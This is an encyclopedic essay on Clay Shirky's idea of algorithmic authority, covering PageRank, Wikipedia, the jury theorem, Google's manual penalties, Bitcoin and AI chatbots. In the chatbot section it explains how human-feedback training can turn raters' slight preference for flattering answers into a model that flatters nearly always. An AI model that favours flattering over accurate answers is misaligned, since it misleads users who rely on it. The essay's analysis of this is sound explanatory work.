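# Clay Shirky's idea of algorithmic authority

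## What did Shirky mean by algorithmic authority?

Algorithmic authority is the trust that people place in the output of a process, such as Google's search ranking or Wikipedia, when no person or institution vouches for the particular result. The American internet writer Clay Shirky gave the term this meaning in a November 2009 blog essay, "A Speculative Post on the Idea of Algorithmic Authority". The debate about the idea concerns both whether a group of people treats a source as authoritative and whether the source deserves it. These questions are easy to confuse, and Shirky's essay is mostly about the first.

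Shirky held a joint appointment in journalism and interactive media at New York University, according to his biography in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). His book *Here Comes Everybody* (2008) was about what loosely connected amateurs can make together. *Here Comes Everybody Review* mentions one example, an encyclopedia larger than the Britannica. The essay grew out of a talk at a Yale conference on the future of journalism, subtitled "Who Will Pay the Messengers?" and announced for 13 and 14 November (Garber 2009, *Yale Conference*). Shirky had noticed people starting to trust a new kind of filter for news and facts, and he wanted to know what sort of trust it was.

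The phrase predates Shirky. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, wrote of "algorithmic authorities" in *things as authorities* (2006), and his examples included Google's page ranking, payment systems and GPS. But Szabo admired devices that nobody can tamper with, such as a clock that keeps an employer from misstating working hours, whereas Shirky meant processes to which almost anyone can contribute almost anything.

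### Khotyn

Shirky opens with the statement "Khotyn is a small town in Moldova", in a passage that the blog post *Clay Shirky on trust, Web, algorithms, authority* reproduces. Most readers have never heard of Khotyn, so they have to decide whether to take his word for it. Shirky writes that they fall back on social judgement, considering whether other people seem to trust him or whether an institution has certified his knowledge of Eastern Europe. But those people and that institution must seem trustworthy too, so somebody has to vouch for them, and somebody else has to vouch for that person. "It's turtles all the way down", Shirky writes, quoting the punchline of an old joke in which a woman claims that the world rests on a giant tortoise, which stands on another tortoise, and so on.

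Khotyn is in Ukraine. Shirky very probably knew this and took the mistake from the Encyclopaedia Britannica. *Bogus Contest* (2005), on Joho the Blog, quotes a January 2005 article in *The Times* about Lucian George, a 12-year-old London schoolboy who had caught Britannica placing "Chochim", another spelling of Khotyn, in Moldova. He found five errors in all and wrote to complain, and the editor wrote back to thank him, according to the BBC report in *Lucian George, Encyclopedia Britannica and Wikipedia* (2005). The law professor Frank Pasquale mentions in *Assessing Algorithmic Authority* that Shirky's essay cites an error in Britannica, and the match with this one is unlikely to be a coincidence. A reader who checked Shirky's opening sentence against that edition would have found the same mistake.

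That reader would be wrong but blameless, and Shirky thinks this matters. He writes that an authoritative source is "a source you and other members of your reference group trust together". The reference group is the people whose shared trust in a source makes it safe for a member to rely on it, such as colleagues, fellow students or the other people at the bar. Shirky compares such reliance to due diligence, the checks a careful buyer makes before a deal so that nobody can later call the buyer negligent. In a passage that Pasquale quotes in *Legal and Algorithmic Authority*, Shirky argues that nobody can be right all the time, but that a person who is wrong "on good authority" is not at fault.

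His other example of a source that everyone accepts is the credit-rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. They gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. An investor who had relied on the grades lost money, but had an excuse that an investor who had acted on a hunch did not. Relying on good authority therefore gives people a better chance of being right and some protection from blame, and that protection can last after the source has stopped being accurate.

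### Accepting the garbage

Shirky defines algorithmic authority as the decision to treat as authoritative an "unmanaged process of extracting value from diverse, untrustworthy sources", although no human vouches for the result by saying "Trust this because you trust me". The P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority* reproduces the definition and most of the argument for it. "Unmanaged" here means that no human approves individual results before they reach the user, though critics dispute the word because people design and adjust the process. Because algorithmic authority is a decision, on this account, a process has authority only if people grant it, however well it is engineered.

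Shirky describes three steps by which a process gains algorithmic authority. In the first, it combines material from many sources that nobody has vetted as a whole, without a manager signing off on the result. Programmers say "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that bad data gives bad answers. Publishers clean their material before printing it for this reason, but an unmanaged process, in Shirky's description, takes in the bad data and is meant to produce something useful anyway. His examples are Google's PageRank, Wikipedia's "post hoc peer review" and Twitscoop, a service that measured what people on Twitter were talking about.

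PageRank was the core of early Google, which Lazer (2015), in *The Rise of the Social Algorithm*, describes as a simple ranking system built on the links among websites. It treats a link from one page to another as a kind of vote. The votes have different weights: a link from a page that itself attracts many good links counts for more, and a page that links to many others divides its weight among them. In the standard form the score of a page $p$ is

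$$PR(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{q \to p} \frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

where the sum runs over every page $q$ that links to $p$, $L(q)$ is the number of links on $q$, and $N$ is the number of pages. The constant $d$, usually 0.85, sets how much the links matter compared with a small equal share that every page gets. The formula is circular, since the score of each page depends on the scores of the pages that link to it. The computer deals with this by giving all pages the same score at the start and recalculating until the numbers settle. Nobody has to name a trustworthy page in advance. Late in the essay Shirky takes back his line about the turtles and says that what we have is "a network of inter-referential turtles", which would do nicely as a description of PageRank.

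On Wikipedia, by contrast, people check text after it is published. A change to most articles appears at once, and volunteers who watch that article or the list of recent changes then keep the edit, rewrite it or undo it. The site stores earlier versions, so anyone can look through an article's whole history, as Ukrainska Pravda points out to its readers. People do plenty of vetting, but readers can see a change before anyone has vetted it, and no named editor is responsible for the page when they open it.

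An online source can still rely on institutional authority, as the old Yahoo directory did. It did the same job as Google, but Yahoo's staff looked at websites and filed the ones they accepted under subject headings. A user who trusted a listing was trusting Yahoo's employees, much as a reader of Britannica trusts its editors. Shirky calls this an institutional model, and one that "failed at scale" because the web grew faster than any staff could read it. He also distinguishes algorithmic authority from WikiLeaks, the Apache software project and Citizendium, an online encyclopedia with expert oversight, because all three rely on people prized for their expertise to do the vetting as a key part of the process.

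At least for news, less of the input is garbage than Shirky's phrase suggests. Adina Levin, who blogged about social software, responded to the essay soon after it appeared, using Google News as her example. Google News composes its front page by computing which stories many outlets are covering. Levin observed that the software replaces the editor who lays out the front page but not the editors who decide what to cover. If no newsroom or blogger reports a local environmental hazard, Google News cannot find it.

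### Good results from poor sources

Shirky's second step is that the process "produces good results, and as a consequence people come to trust it". He doesn't explain how sources that are by definition untrustworthy could produce good results, but a little arithmetic shows that they can. The example below illustrates this, though neither Google nor Wikipedia works this way.

Suppose that each source is right 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers, such as whether Khotyn is in Ukraine or Moldova. If the sources make their mistakes independently, the majority of three sources is right about 65% of the time, the majority of 11 about 75%, and the majority of 101 about 98%. For the majority of 101 to be wrong, at least 51 have to err on the same question, and on average only about 40 do. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785.

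Independence does all the work. If the 101 sources all copy one of their number, there is really only one source, and the figure falls back to 60%. Much less copying already does serious damage:

| How the 101 sources answer | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| All independently | about 98% |
| 21 share one answer, 80 independently | about 71% |
| 51 share one answer, 50 independently | 60% |
| All share one answer | 60% |

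Once 51 of 101 sources share an answer, they are the majority, and the other 50 don't affect the result. A majority can also be less reliable than a single source. If each source is right only 40% of the time, because some common prejudice misleads them all, the majority of 101 independent sources is right about 2% of the time. A hundred web pages that took Khotyn's location from Britannica would have outvoted Lucian George.

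Three years before Shirky, Szabo had already commented that the more independent people one asks for the time, the harder it is for a colluding minority to deceive. In *Turtles all the way down* (2010), a veteran journalist who admired Shirky's essay complained that people who invoke the wisdom of crowds tend to forget its conditions. James Surowiecki, who popularized the phrase, had claimed wisdom only for crowds that meet certain conditions, including diversity.

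Levin's examples fit this pattern. Google News did well on an earthquake or a stock market crash, where hundreds of newsrooms cover the same event. Facebook's news feed had to predict what would interest one particular person from a few hundred friends and updates, and the blogger Louis Gray missed the news that his sister had had a baby. Levin concluded that whether to rely on an algorithm depends on the algorithm and the domain.

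Wikipedia needs a different explanation because it does not count votes. The P2P Foundation presents Shirky's argument alongside a typology by the media scholar Henry Jenkins, who separates systems that aggregate many anonymous choices, such as the news-ranking site Digg, from those in which people deliberate, such as Wikipedia. In a deliberating group, one person who knows the answer can prevail over a hundred who don't, if the others recognise that the correction is right. Lucian George had to write a letter to get Khotyn's location changed, whereas on Wikipedia he could have changed it himself in a minute, though someone else could have changed it back.

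The usual evidence that this works is a 2005 comparison in *Nature*, which found an average of 3.9 errors per science article in Wikipedia and 2.9 in Britannica. Enthusiasts cited it as proof that the two were equally accurate, which annoyed the journalist in *Turtles all the way down*. His annoyance was reasonable, because Wikipedia averaged about a third more errors. Britannica disputed the whole study. The gap hardly matters for Shirky's purpose, because people come to trust a source that is good enough for what they want, and Wikipedia was also free.

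### Trusting it together

The third step comes when people learn that others trust the same source. Until then, Shirky considers it only a valuable tool, even if many people trust it separately. Suppose two friends disagree about a date and one of them reads it out from Wikipedia. If each knows that the other accepts Wikipedia, that settles the argument, and looking something up there counts, for them, as answering the question. Without that knowledge, the friend who read out the date couldn't be sure it would end the argument, even if the other did trust the site.

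Shirky explains the change with a formula from the philosopher John Searle, who analysed social facts as having the form "X counts as Y in C". A printed piece of paper (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C) because people there accept it as money. In Shirky's case, X is Wikipedia, Y is an acceptable source of answers, and C is a particular group. A group of friends can accept an article as settling a question while their history professor rejects it, and neither side has misunderstood what authority is. Shirky is therefore impatient with critics who say that Wikipedia is not an authoritative source. In his view, they present a fact about their own group as a fact about Wikipedia, since authority is "a social agreement, not a culturally independent fact".

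One early reader thought Shirky had slid from saying that a claim is accepted to saying that it is true. The blog post *Algorithmic authority* (2010), drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, argued that a search result or a recommendation is a claim to truth, and that an audience that accepts such a claim makes it valid for that audience without making it true. This seems right. Americans can make paper into money by agreeing that it is money, and a group can make Wikipedia its accepted reference in the same way, but no group can put Khotyn in Moldova by agreeing that it is there. Shirky does not quite say that agreement makes a claim true, because his second step requires good results before anyone begins to trust a source. Searle's formula, however, explains only how a source gains its standing. It doesn't cover whether the results stay good, and the rating agencies kept their standing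 for years while their ratings got worse.

The account also fits Wikipedia better than it fits later versions of Google. Lazer notes that Google began to personalise its results using past searches and location. Two friends who look up the same question may therefore get different lists, so it means less for them to say that they both checked.

### From the bar bet to the dissertation

In 2009, Shirky saw algorithmic authority as limited but growing. He imagined a spectrum of authority, from a source good enough to settle a bet in a bar to one a doctoral candidate could cite when defending a dissertation, and he put most uses at the time near "the inebriated end". He claimed that more groups would come to accept algorithmic sources for more kinds of question, and that institutions would lose their monopoly in news and other fields. He was bolder by 2011. In an interview with the writer Maria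 Bustillos, which the Wikipedia newsletter column *In the news* (2011) picked up, he said that if Wikipedia works better than Britannica, it threatens a whole theory of knowledge along with Britannica's standing as a source.

Shirky acknowledged that some kinds of knowledge do not allow any test of accuracy, and he called these "epistemological potholes". He also admitted that his definition does not clearly settle some cases. People trust a spreadsheet to handle more data than they could inspect by eye, and they trust scientific findings partly because of the scientific method. Both look like trust in a process, and both are older than Google. The spreadsheet is perhaps easier to exclude, since it does nothing to improve bad data. Science is harder to exclude because, although approval by a journal's reviewers and editors looks institutional, much of the confidence in a finding comes after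 publication, when other laboratories that nobody appointed get the same result.

Shirky's favourite example of algorithmic authority is Wikipedia, which readers can rely on without having to trust its individual contributors. But it is not algorithmic in the way that PageRank is, because people write the sentences and decide which ones stay. Shirky conceded this and suggested that another name might be better.

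## Is shared trust in an unmanaged process enough?

Shirky was ready to give up the word "algorithmic", but his argument depends on the word "unmanaged", which separates Google from the old Yahoo directory. If people at Google also decide which sites rank high or low, trust in its ranking starts to look like trust in a company. A more basic objection is that a group can agree to trust a source that doesn't deserve it, whether or not anyone manages the source.

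### Penalties by hand

A site owner commented on *Assessing Algorithmic Authority*, Frank Pasquale's 2009 reply to Shirky. At the time, Google publicly displayed a PageRank score from 0 to 10 for each page, and one of the owner's sites had fallen from 6 to 0 after the owner refused to follow Google's rules on paid links. The owner argued that the site was still as useful to its readers as before, and added that Google also penalises sites by hand in its search results, where ordinary users can't see it.

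According to Google's *Manual actions report*, a help page for site owners, software catches most spam, but a human reviewer can also decide that a site breaks the spam policies. In most such cases, Google ranks the site lower or leaves it out of search results "without any visual indication to the user". It does notify the site's owner.

Reviewers have a good reason to penalise bought links. PageRank treats links as votes, so a thousand links bought by one person represent only one person's opinion. Penalising them protects the independence that the majority-vote illustration depended on. Shirky wanted an unmanaged process that gives good results, but in web search some of the good results come from this kind of management.

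In Europe, Google has recently given up some of this power. Publishers had complained that its policy against "site reputation abuse" cost them advertising revenue, and the European Commission opened an inquiry, according to medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026). The policy targets third-party material that trades on a respected site's ranking, such as a page of discount codes on a newspaper's website. To settle the case, Google said it would stop applying manual spam demotions for users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein from 30 August 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026). The policy still applies elsewhere, so a site that a reviewer has demoted may rank lower in Zurich than in Vienna for the same search.

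Shirky's narrower claim that the process "doesn't rely on any human manager to sign off on the results" still holds. The reviewer never sees the list that a searcher in Zurich gets. Google's reviewers remove sites but don't approve the ones that remain, whereas Yahoo's staff chose which sites to include, so a site's presence in Google's results doesn't mean that anyone recommended it.

But the claim is less reassuring than it seems, because the people who write the ranking rules can favour a site without looking at any individual result. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search's ranking favours other services of its parent company, Alphabet, including its price-comparison and flight-search services. Caitlin Lustig's *Algorithmic Authority* recounts the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie's argument that ranking algorithms have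 to look fully automatic for people to accept them as legitimate, although they often aren't. If he is right, "unmanaged" partly describes what users believe about Google, and Google has an interest in maintaining that belief.

### News without an answer key

Pasquale worried more about the rules than about the reviewers. Google's ranking rules are trade secrets, and they probably change so fast that he doubted a snapshot would reveal much about their biases. The sociologist Herbert Gans had sat in American newsrooms to write *Deciding What's News*, and Pasquale could not imagine anyone doing the same at Google News. He complained that outsiders had no way of finding out whether Google was worse than the companies it was displacing, though he did not claim that it was.

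Shirky suggested that people put up with the huge inequality of attention on the web because it looks like the outcome of a vote or a market. Votes and markets seem fair because everyone knows the rule for winning, but nobody outside Google knows the rule it uses to rank pages. Google could fairly defend this secrecy by saying that publishing the rule would tell spammers how to beat it, but that defence doesn't help searchers judge the ranking.

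Pasquale also doubted that anyone could say what a good result would be in news. He feared that Shirky's "epistemological potholes", where no test of accuracy is possible, "are in fact larger than the road itself". A reader can look up which country Khotyn is in, but not whether a distant war or a local scandal should lead the front page. That choice affects what people argue about and vote on.

This damages the second step of Shirky's account, where good results lead people to trust the process. If nobody can score the results, something else must be producing the trust, and Pasquale suggests it is attention. He argued that a society that obsesses over the top stories in Google News has made them important, and that it would be a mistake to assume people obsess over them because they were important already. Suppose a minor story reaches the top and a minister has to answer questions about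 it. Newspapers now have a reason to cover it, and since Google News favours stories that many outlets cover, their coverage keeps it there and makes the algorithm appear to have chosen well.

The objection doesn't apply to dates and place names, which are what people bet on in bars. But Shirky meant his idea to cover news as well, and for news he needs to give a reason for the trust other than accuracy.

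### Accepted and deserved authority

A source has accepted authority in a group if members treat its answers as settling a question. It has deserved authority if relying on it makes them more likely to be right. Shirky's definition covers only accepted authority, and he had a reason to stop there: "there's no root authority to construct from", as quoted by the P2P Foundation.

Even without a root authority, people can still ask whether a group chose well. A railway timetable has no root authority behind it either, but passengers soon find out whether the trains run as listed.

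Legal scholars disagree on the same point. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, defines epistemic authority as the capacity to shape what others believe. The law professor Brian Leiter, whose work the essay discusses, ties it to helping people believe what is true when they would otherwise be likely to believe falsehoods. The conspiracy movement QAnon, one of the essay's examples, has great influence over belief but fails Leiter's test. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *algorithmic displacement of social trust* adds that a process can also be sound but untrusted. Trusting an unsound process exposes people to error, but a sound one can't spread knowledge if nobody trusts it.

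In *Knowledge, Democracy, and the Internet*, Mößner and Kitcher (2017) take up Shirky's term and ask whether people have really replaced experts with algorithms. They start from a "seeker", someone who wants the answer to a particular question. Seekers choose sources by social markers, which are signs of reliability they have learned from the people around them, such as a medical degree or publication in a respected journal. Small children believe everyone until they notice that people disagree, and then they begin to choose whom to trust.

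On this account, nobody begins from a root authority, so a whole society might have begun with bad markers and kept them. The two philosophers reply that people can now do things their ancestors would have thought miraculous, and that this growing power over nature is evidence that inquiry has improved. This is a better answer than Shirky's to the regress of authorities, because it tests agreement against something outside itself.

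A source is epistemically opaque to seekers who can't use any of their markers to vouch for it. Opacity is different from anonymity. A blog post about the health effects of red wine may carry its author's full name, but the reader still doesn't know whether the author has seen the evidence or sells wine. WikiLeaks hides the names of its informants, but seekers know that its staff check documents for signs of forgery and that the people a leak embarrasses will try hard to discredit it.

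Mößner and Kitcher explain the rise of Wikipedia in the same way. Academics distrusted it at first because they expected the uninformed to drown out everyone else. Wikipedia then encouraged people with technical knowledge to contribute, academics began correcting articles in their own fields, and other academics learned of this. They could then judge Wikipedia by a marker they already used, correction by people who know the subject. Mößner and Kitcher call this a conservative extension of the existing division of labour between experts and everyone else. Shirky, by contrast, had written that the decision to trust Google's search "can't be explained as a simple extension of previous models".

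They are probably right about the academics. But few of the friends in the bar know who corrects the articles. They trust Wikipedia because they have used it many times and usually found it reliable, which is Shirky's second step. Mößner and Kitcher also allow for trust based on experience. A traveller who tries a few hotels that Tripadvisor recommends learns whether its reviewers share her tastes, even if she doesn't know how the site works. But she can do this only because she finds out whether each hotel was good, while someone who reads an encyclopedia article about a stranger usually doesn't find out whether it was accurate.

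Searchers can apply their markers to the sites Google lists, and will probably do better with the Mayo Clinic's page than with one that has no medical connections. But they can't apply those markers to Google's ranking rules, which are secret, so they can't judge what it has left out.

The Knight Institute's essay is more pessimistic, arguing that algorithms push aside the older ways of vetting claims. Votes on the discussion site Reddit work well for finding a good joke but poorly for learning the risks of a vaccine. Posts that rise because they hold people's attention may be true, but "only accidentally". The disagreement with Mößner and Kitcher is smaller than it looks, because the services differ. Wikipedia inherited the old checks and experts, while a feed that a company tunes to keep people scrolling did not.

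### Wendy Doniger's page

Wikipedia's checks can fail too, and Mößner and Kitcher describe a case from the months before Shirky's essay. In 2009 the Wikipedia page for Wendy Doniger, a University of Chicago historian of religions known for her studies of Hinduism, gave a very brief outline of her career, followed by a long "Criticism" section that quoted attacks on her as crude and unreliable. When a reader, whom Mößner and Kitcher call M, recommended Doniger's books to others, they replied that she was "very controversial" and cited Wikipedia as their authority.

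M wrote to Doniger, who explained that people had already tried to correct the page but somebody always undid their work. M then spent a month researching a neutral biography. On 4 August M posted it in stages over 26 minutes, with a fuller list of publications and a more balanced set of reviews. Less than a minute after the last change, an editor called Priyanath deleted everything. M put it back, and the two kept deleting and restoring it until early the next morning.

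The page settled down within two days, but in October another editor tried to restore the hostile version. M and an ally called Goethean fought this off. M was about to go back to work and could no longer watch the page, so M suggested that Doniger use a small university fund for research assistants to pay Goethean to look after it. By 2016 the page was normal.

In this episode, an open argument produced an accurate page without a panel of Sanskrit scholars to settle it. But it took an unusually patient volunteer with a free month, and then a university's money. Wikipedia already had rules protecting living people from this kind of article, and the hostile version seems to have broken them, but the rules had no effect until somebody fought to have them enforced. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, thinks the usual result is worse. He argues that experts don't have time for endless disputes,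 so an article's quality depends on its most persistent and aggressive editors.

Those who warned M about Doniger made a reasonable mistake by trusting a generally good encyclopedia on a page where it was bad. In his 2010 blog post *Algorithmic authority*, Adrian Chan complained that Shirky's term confuses confidence in a method with the correctness of a particular result. He found a similar confusion in the passage about Khotyn, where Shirky treats trust in a person and trust in a position as the same kind of social judgement, although trusting the Clay you know is different from trusting a professor named Clay. Chan was responding to Adina Levin's example of the Facebook feed that hid a birth from the baby's uncle. The distinction between method and result fits that example well, because a feed that sorts most updates tolerably can still hide an important one.

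The markers that persuaded the academics support trust in Wikipedia's method. To judge a single article, a reader has to look at its editing history or the discussion behind it, and many readers don't know to do so. The German Wikipedia has tried to help by labelling some articles as worth reading or excellent. Users award these labels after reviewing an article, so people do vouch for those pages.

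### When errors breed

Mößner and Kitcher worry most about what they call the cascade, an idea they draw from the Victorian philosopher William Clifford. People judge a new source partly by what they already believe. Someone who has picked up enough false beliefs will misjudge the next source, pick up more false beliefs from it, and be worse at judging the one after that.

Mößner and Kitcher thought that personalised search would contribute to this process. For example, a man who constantly worries about ulcers keeps visiting websites about them. When he has stomach pains, personalised results send him back to the same sites, whereas a doctor would have diagnosed indigestion. Mößner and Kitcher wanted search engines to offer unpersonalised results with one click. They doubted that companies would go further and promote opposing views, because advertisers pay to reach people with particular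 opinions.

Their account describes Google in about 2014, when it drew on a user's earlier searches, Gmail and the social network Google+. Google has since closed Google+ to the public, and an account that old can't show how much Google personalises its results in 2026. The worry also applies to YouTube. The Knight Institute's essay cites a 2020 study by Hussein and colleagues, who found that personalisation based on what people had watched increased the misinformation in their YouTube search results and recommendations.

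Shared trust can make a cascade harder to stop. If the members of a reference group all receive the same errors, each finds that the others agree, and the source gains authority while ceasing to deserve it. The protection from blame that Shirky describes also discourages correction, since nobody in the group will think a member careless for repeating what everyone believes.

### Bitcoin users and their algorithm

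In *Algorithmic Authority* (2015), Lustig and her colleague Bonnie Nardi widened Shirky's phrase to mean the legitimate power of algorithms to direct what people do, as well as to affect what they consider true. Lustig's example of direction is Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs where software helps decide which workers get which tasks. Those workers can follow the software without believing anything it tells them, whereas accepting a date from Wikipedia means believing it.

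Lustig and Nardi studied the users of Bitcoin, a digital currency that no bank or government manages. The users' computers keep a shared public ledger and check every payment against it, so that nobody can spend the same coin twice. Andreas Antonopoulos, a Bitcoin executive they quote, argued that nobody needs to trust any individual participant, provided that honest participants control more than half of the computing power. This is close to Shirky's idea of getting something dependable out of untrustworthy sources. Pasquale's complaint about secrecy does not apply to Bitcoin, because anyone can read its code.

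The researchers posted a survey on two Bitcoin forums in October 2013 and received 510 responses, then interviewed 22 of the respondents in the spring of 2014. Men made up 96% of the survey's respondents and all of the interviewees, and 59% of those who gave a political label chose "libertarian". This group was especially likely to prefer code to human judgement.

Many of the Bitcoin users studied preferred the software to banks and governments, which they considered corrupt or incompetent. One interviewee liked that it "isn't political". Yet 30% of those surveyed were not necessarily opposed to some government regulation. Most interviewees often spent two or three hours a day reading about Bitcoin or talking to other users. They enjoyed this, but they also needed to work out whom to trust, since they could not tell from the code whether a business that held their coins was honest. MtGox,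 an exchange that had been handling 70% of all Bitcoin transactions, shut down in February 2014, and its owners said bitcoins worth $480 million had gone missing. Interviewees thought it should have had more human oversight.

The ledger itself had also needed rescuing. Version 0.8 of the Bitcoin software accepted a block of transactions that version 0.7 did not recognise, and the network split between two incompatible ledgers. The operators of the big mining pools, which combine many users' computing power, met in a chat room and agreed to use their joint majority to force everyone back onto one ledger. Bitcoin users call such a move a 51% attack, and it is what the system most needs to prevent. According to Vitalik Buterin, a prominent member of the community, users regarded this one as legitimate.

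## Do AI chatbots have algorithmic authority?

Chatbots are an awkward case for Shirky, who thought that authority came from people trusting a source together. Two people who ask ChatGPT the same question can get different answers without anything having gone wrong. Bitcoin users, by contrast, all rely on one ledger, and they treated it as an emergency when that ledger split in two. In one respect, the term "algorithmic authority" fits chatbots better than it fits Wikipedia, because a computer writes the sentences.

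### Raters instead of editors

AI chatbots match the first step in Shirky's account of algorithmic authority. They run on large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from an enormous quantity of text. That text includes textbooks and newspapers, but also forum arguments, sales copy and much else that nobody has checked. No employee reads an answer before it reaches the user.

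Chatbots now also combine a language model with tools that search the web, retrieve documents and write code to analyse data, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, told a journalism conference (Lichtenberg, *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'*, 2026). Searching the web brings in new unreliable material. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools would ideally use a curated, verified database instead of pulling data from across the internet. Such a database would be closer to the old Yahoo directory.

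The companies do a good deal of managing, however. They choose the text that a model learns from, and then they steer its answers by human feedback training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. From many such choices, a second program learns to give each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

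$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The company then adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the way it wrote before. In the textbook version, the ideal result is a model that gives each answer with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the answer's probability before the adjustment and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

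Suppose that raters choose a flattering answer over a more accurate one 60% of the time, and that the model used to give the two equally often. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the adjusted model gives the flattering answer about 98% of the time, because the raters' odds of 3 to 2 become odds of about 58 to 1. The raters' slight preference for flattery becomes a near-certainty, just as an equally slight lean towards the truth did in the jury example. Real training involves far more than two answers, and companies can also reward answers that a computer can check, but a small preference for flattery can still have a large effect.

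The raters judge samples during training and never see the answer a particular user gets, so the process is still unmanaged in Shirky's narrow sense. But they have more influence than the Google reviewer who demotes a site, because their preferences affect the wording of every answer. Outsiders can see about as little of this as Pasquale could of Google's ranking rules.

### Deadlines in Michigan

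Chatbots now answer many questions well. Narayanan said that they rarely make notorious errors any more, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", and that the remaining problems are "gradually getting solved". Velez said that a year earlier he would have told voters to use an internet search instead, but that the AI tools were becoming more accurate.

Tests partly support them. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

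In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Caulfield, an expert NPR consulted, said that a teacher whose students did as well with a traditional search engine "would be ecstatic". The comparison is fair for Shirky's purpose because a source can gain authority without being flawless, as Wikipedia did.

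Chatbots have done worse on questions about how to vote. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. About 6% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

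The rates for individual chatbots varied widely. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. A month earlier, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) had reported on a study with a failure rate of nearly a third. That study also counted incomplete answers as failures, so the difference between its figure and the later average doesn't show that chatbots improved.

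In the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT's guide for one Missouri address included a Senate race that wasn't taking place. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in.

The mistakes often came from inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated. This is the copying problem from the jury example, since pages written with the same few models aren't independent sources. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for partners to supply trusted election information, but significant errors still got through.

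Language models are poorly suited to questions about local voting rules, because training improves their average performance, which favours common questions over rare ones. Far more pages mention the capital of Michigan than the registration deadlines for its 4th congressional district. Claude gave dates for those deadlines that were later than the real ones. A chatbot may answer both kinds of question in the same tone. Levin's advice to judge an algorithm by its domain is hard to follow because a chatbot will answer questions in almost any domain, and someone who has found it right on many common questions has little reason to doubt its next answer.

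Haner found in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026), for the Pew Research Center, that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure leaves out users who didn't notice the errors they saw, and it may include some who disbelieved accurate reports.

### Same chatbot, different answers

About half of American adults use chatbots and a quarter use them daily, according to Pew figures that Novak reported in *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (2026). Rainie and Anderson (2026) reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% had used a language model in the past week. People who never open a chatbot still encounter the technology on Google. Eddy (2026) found in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of adults see AI summaries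 in search results at least sometimes.

None of this shows that people trust chatbots as a group, which Shirky's third step requires. Heavy use doesn't even imply approval, since 39% of the users in Rainie and Anderson's survey said they were becoming too dependent on language models for answers.

The social network X provides better evidence. Narayanan noted that people there already settle arguments by asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, and that most who do so are conservatives with little trust in the established media. Everyone following the argument can read Grok's reply, so asking it is like reading Wikipedia aloud in a bar. As Searle's formula implies, this works only within a group that trusts Grok, because an opponent who distrusts it has no reason to concede.

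ChatGPT may be an accepted source among students but not between students and professors. Shirky, now New York University's vice provost for AI and technology in education, told Washington Square News in October 2025 that students are only moderately willing to tell their teachers when they have used AI. If so, ChatGPT doesn't protect students as the rating agencies protected investors, because a student who hands in an invented quotation can hardly excuse it by saying it came from ChatGPT.

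If each member of a group gets a different answer, it is also unclear what the group shares. A model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, and its answer also depends on the wording of the question and the earlier conversation. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that MIT researchers are studying how chatbots' answers on elections differ between users, but that they said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in only a handful of cases, so two friends who ask ChatGPT for the date of a battle will probably get the same one.

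The friends can also share trust in the chatbot itself, much as two patients can trust the same doctor while receiving different advice. This is enough for questions with a settled answer. On a contested question, each friend may come away with support for their own side, and they have no common page to argue over.

Chatbot users don't share a common page, so no user can correct the source for everyone else. A correction typed into a chatbot usually stays in that conversation, and other users keep getting the old answer until the company changes the model or a web search turns up something better. Chatbots therefore have no real counterpart to the "post hoc peer review" that Shirky admired in Wikipedia.

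Adrian Chan, one of Shirky's early critics, argues in *Principles of Social Interaction Design, Revisited for AI* (2026) that AI is not the next social medium, because people don't find each other or build reputations there. Each exchange is between one person and one system. He also argues that no speaker is behind the words, although both conversation and the law presume one. If he is right, a chatbot meets Shirky's condition that no human vouches for the result, but it sounds as if someone does.

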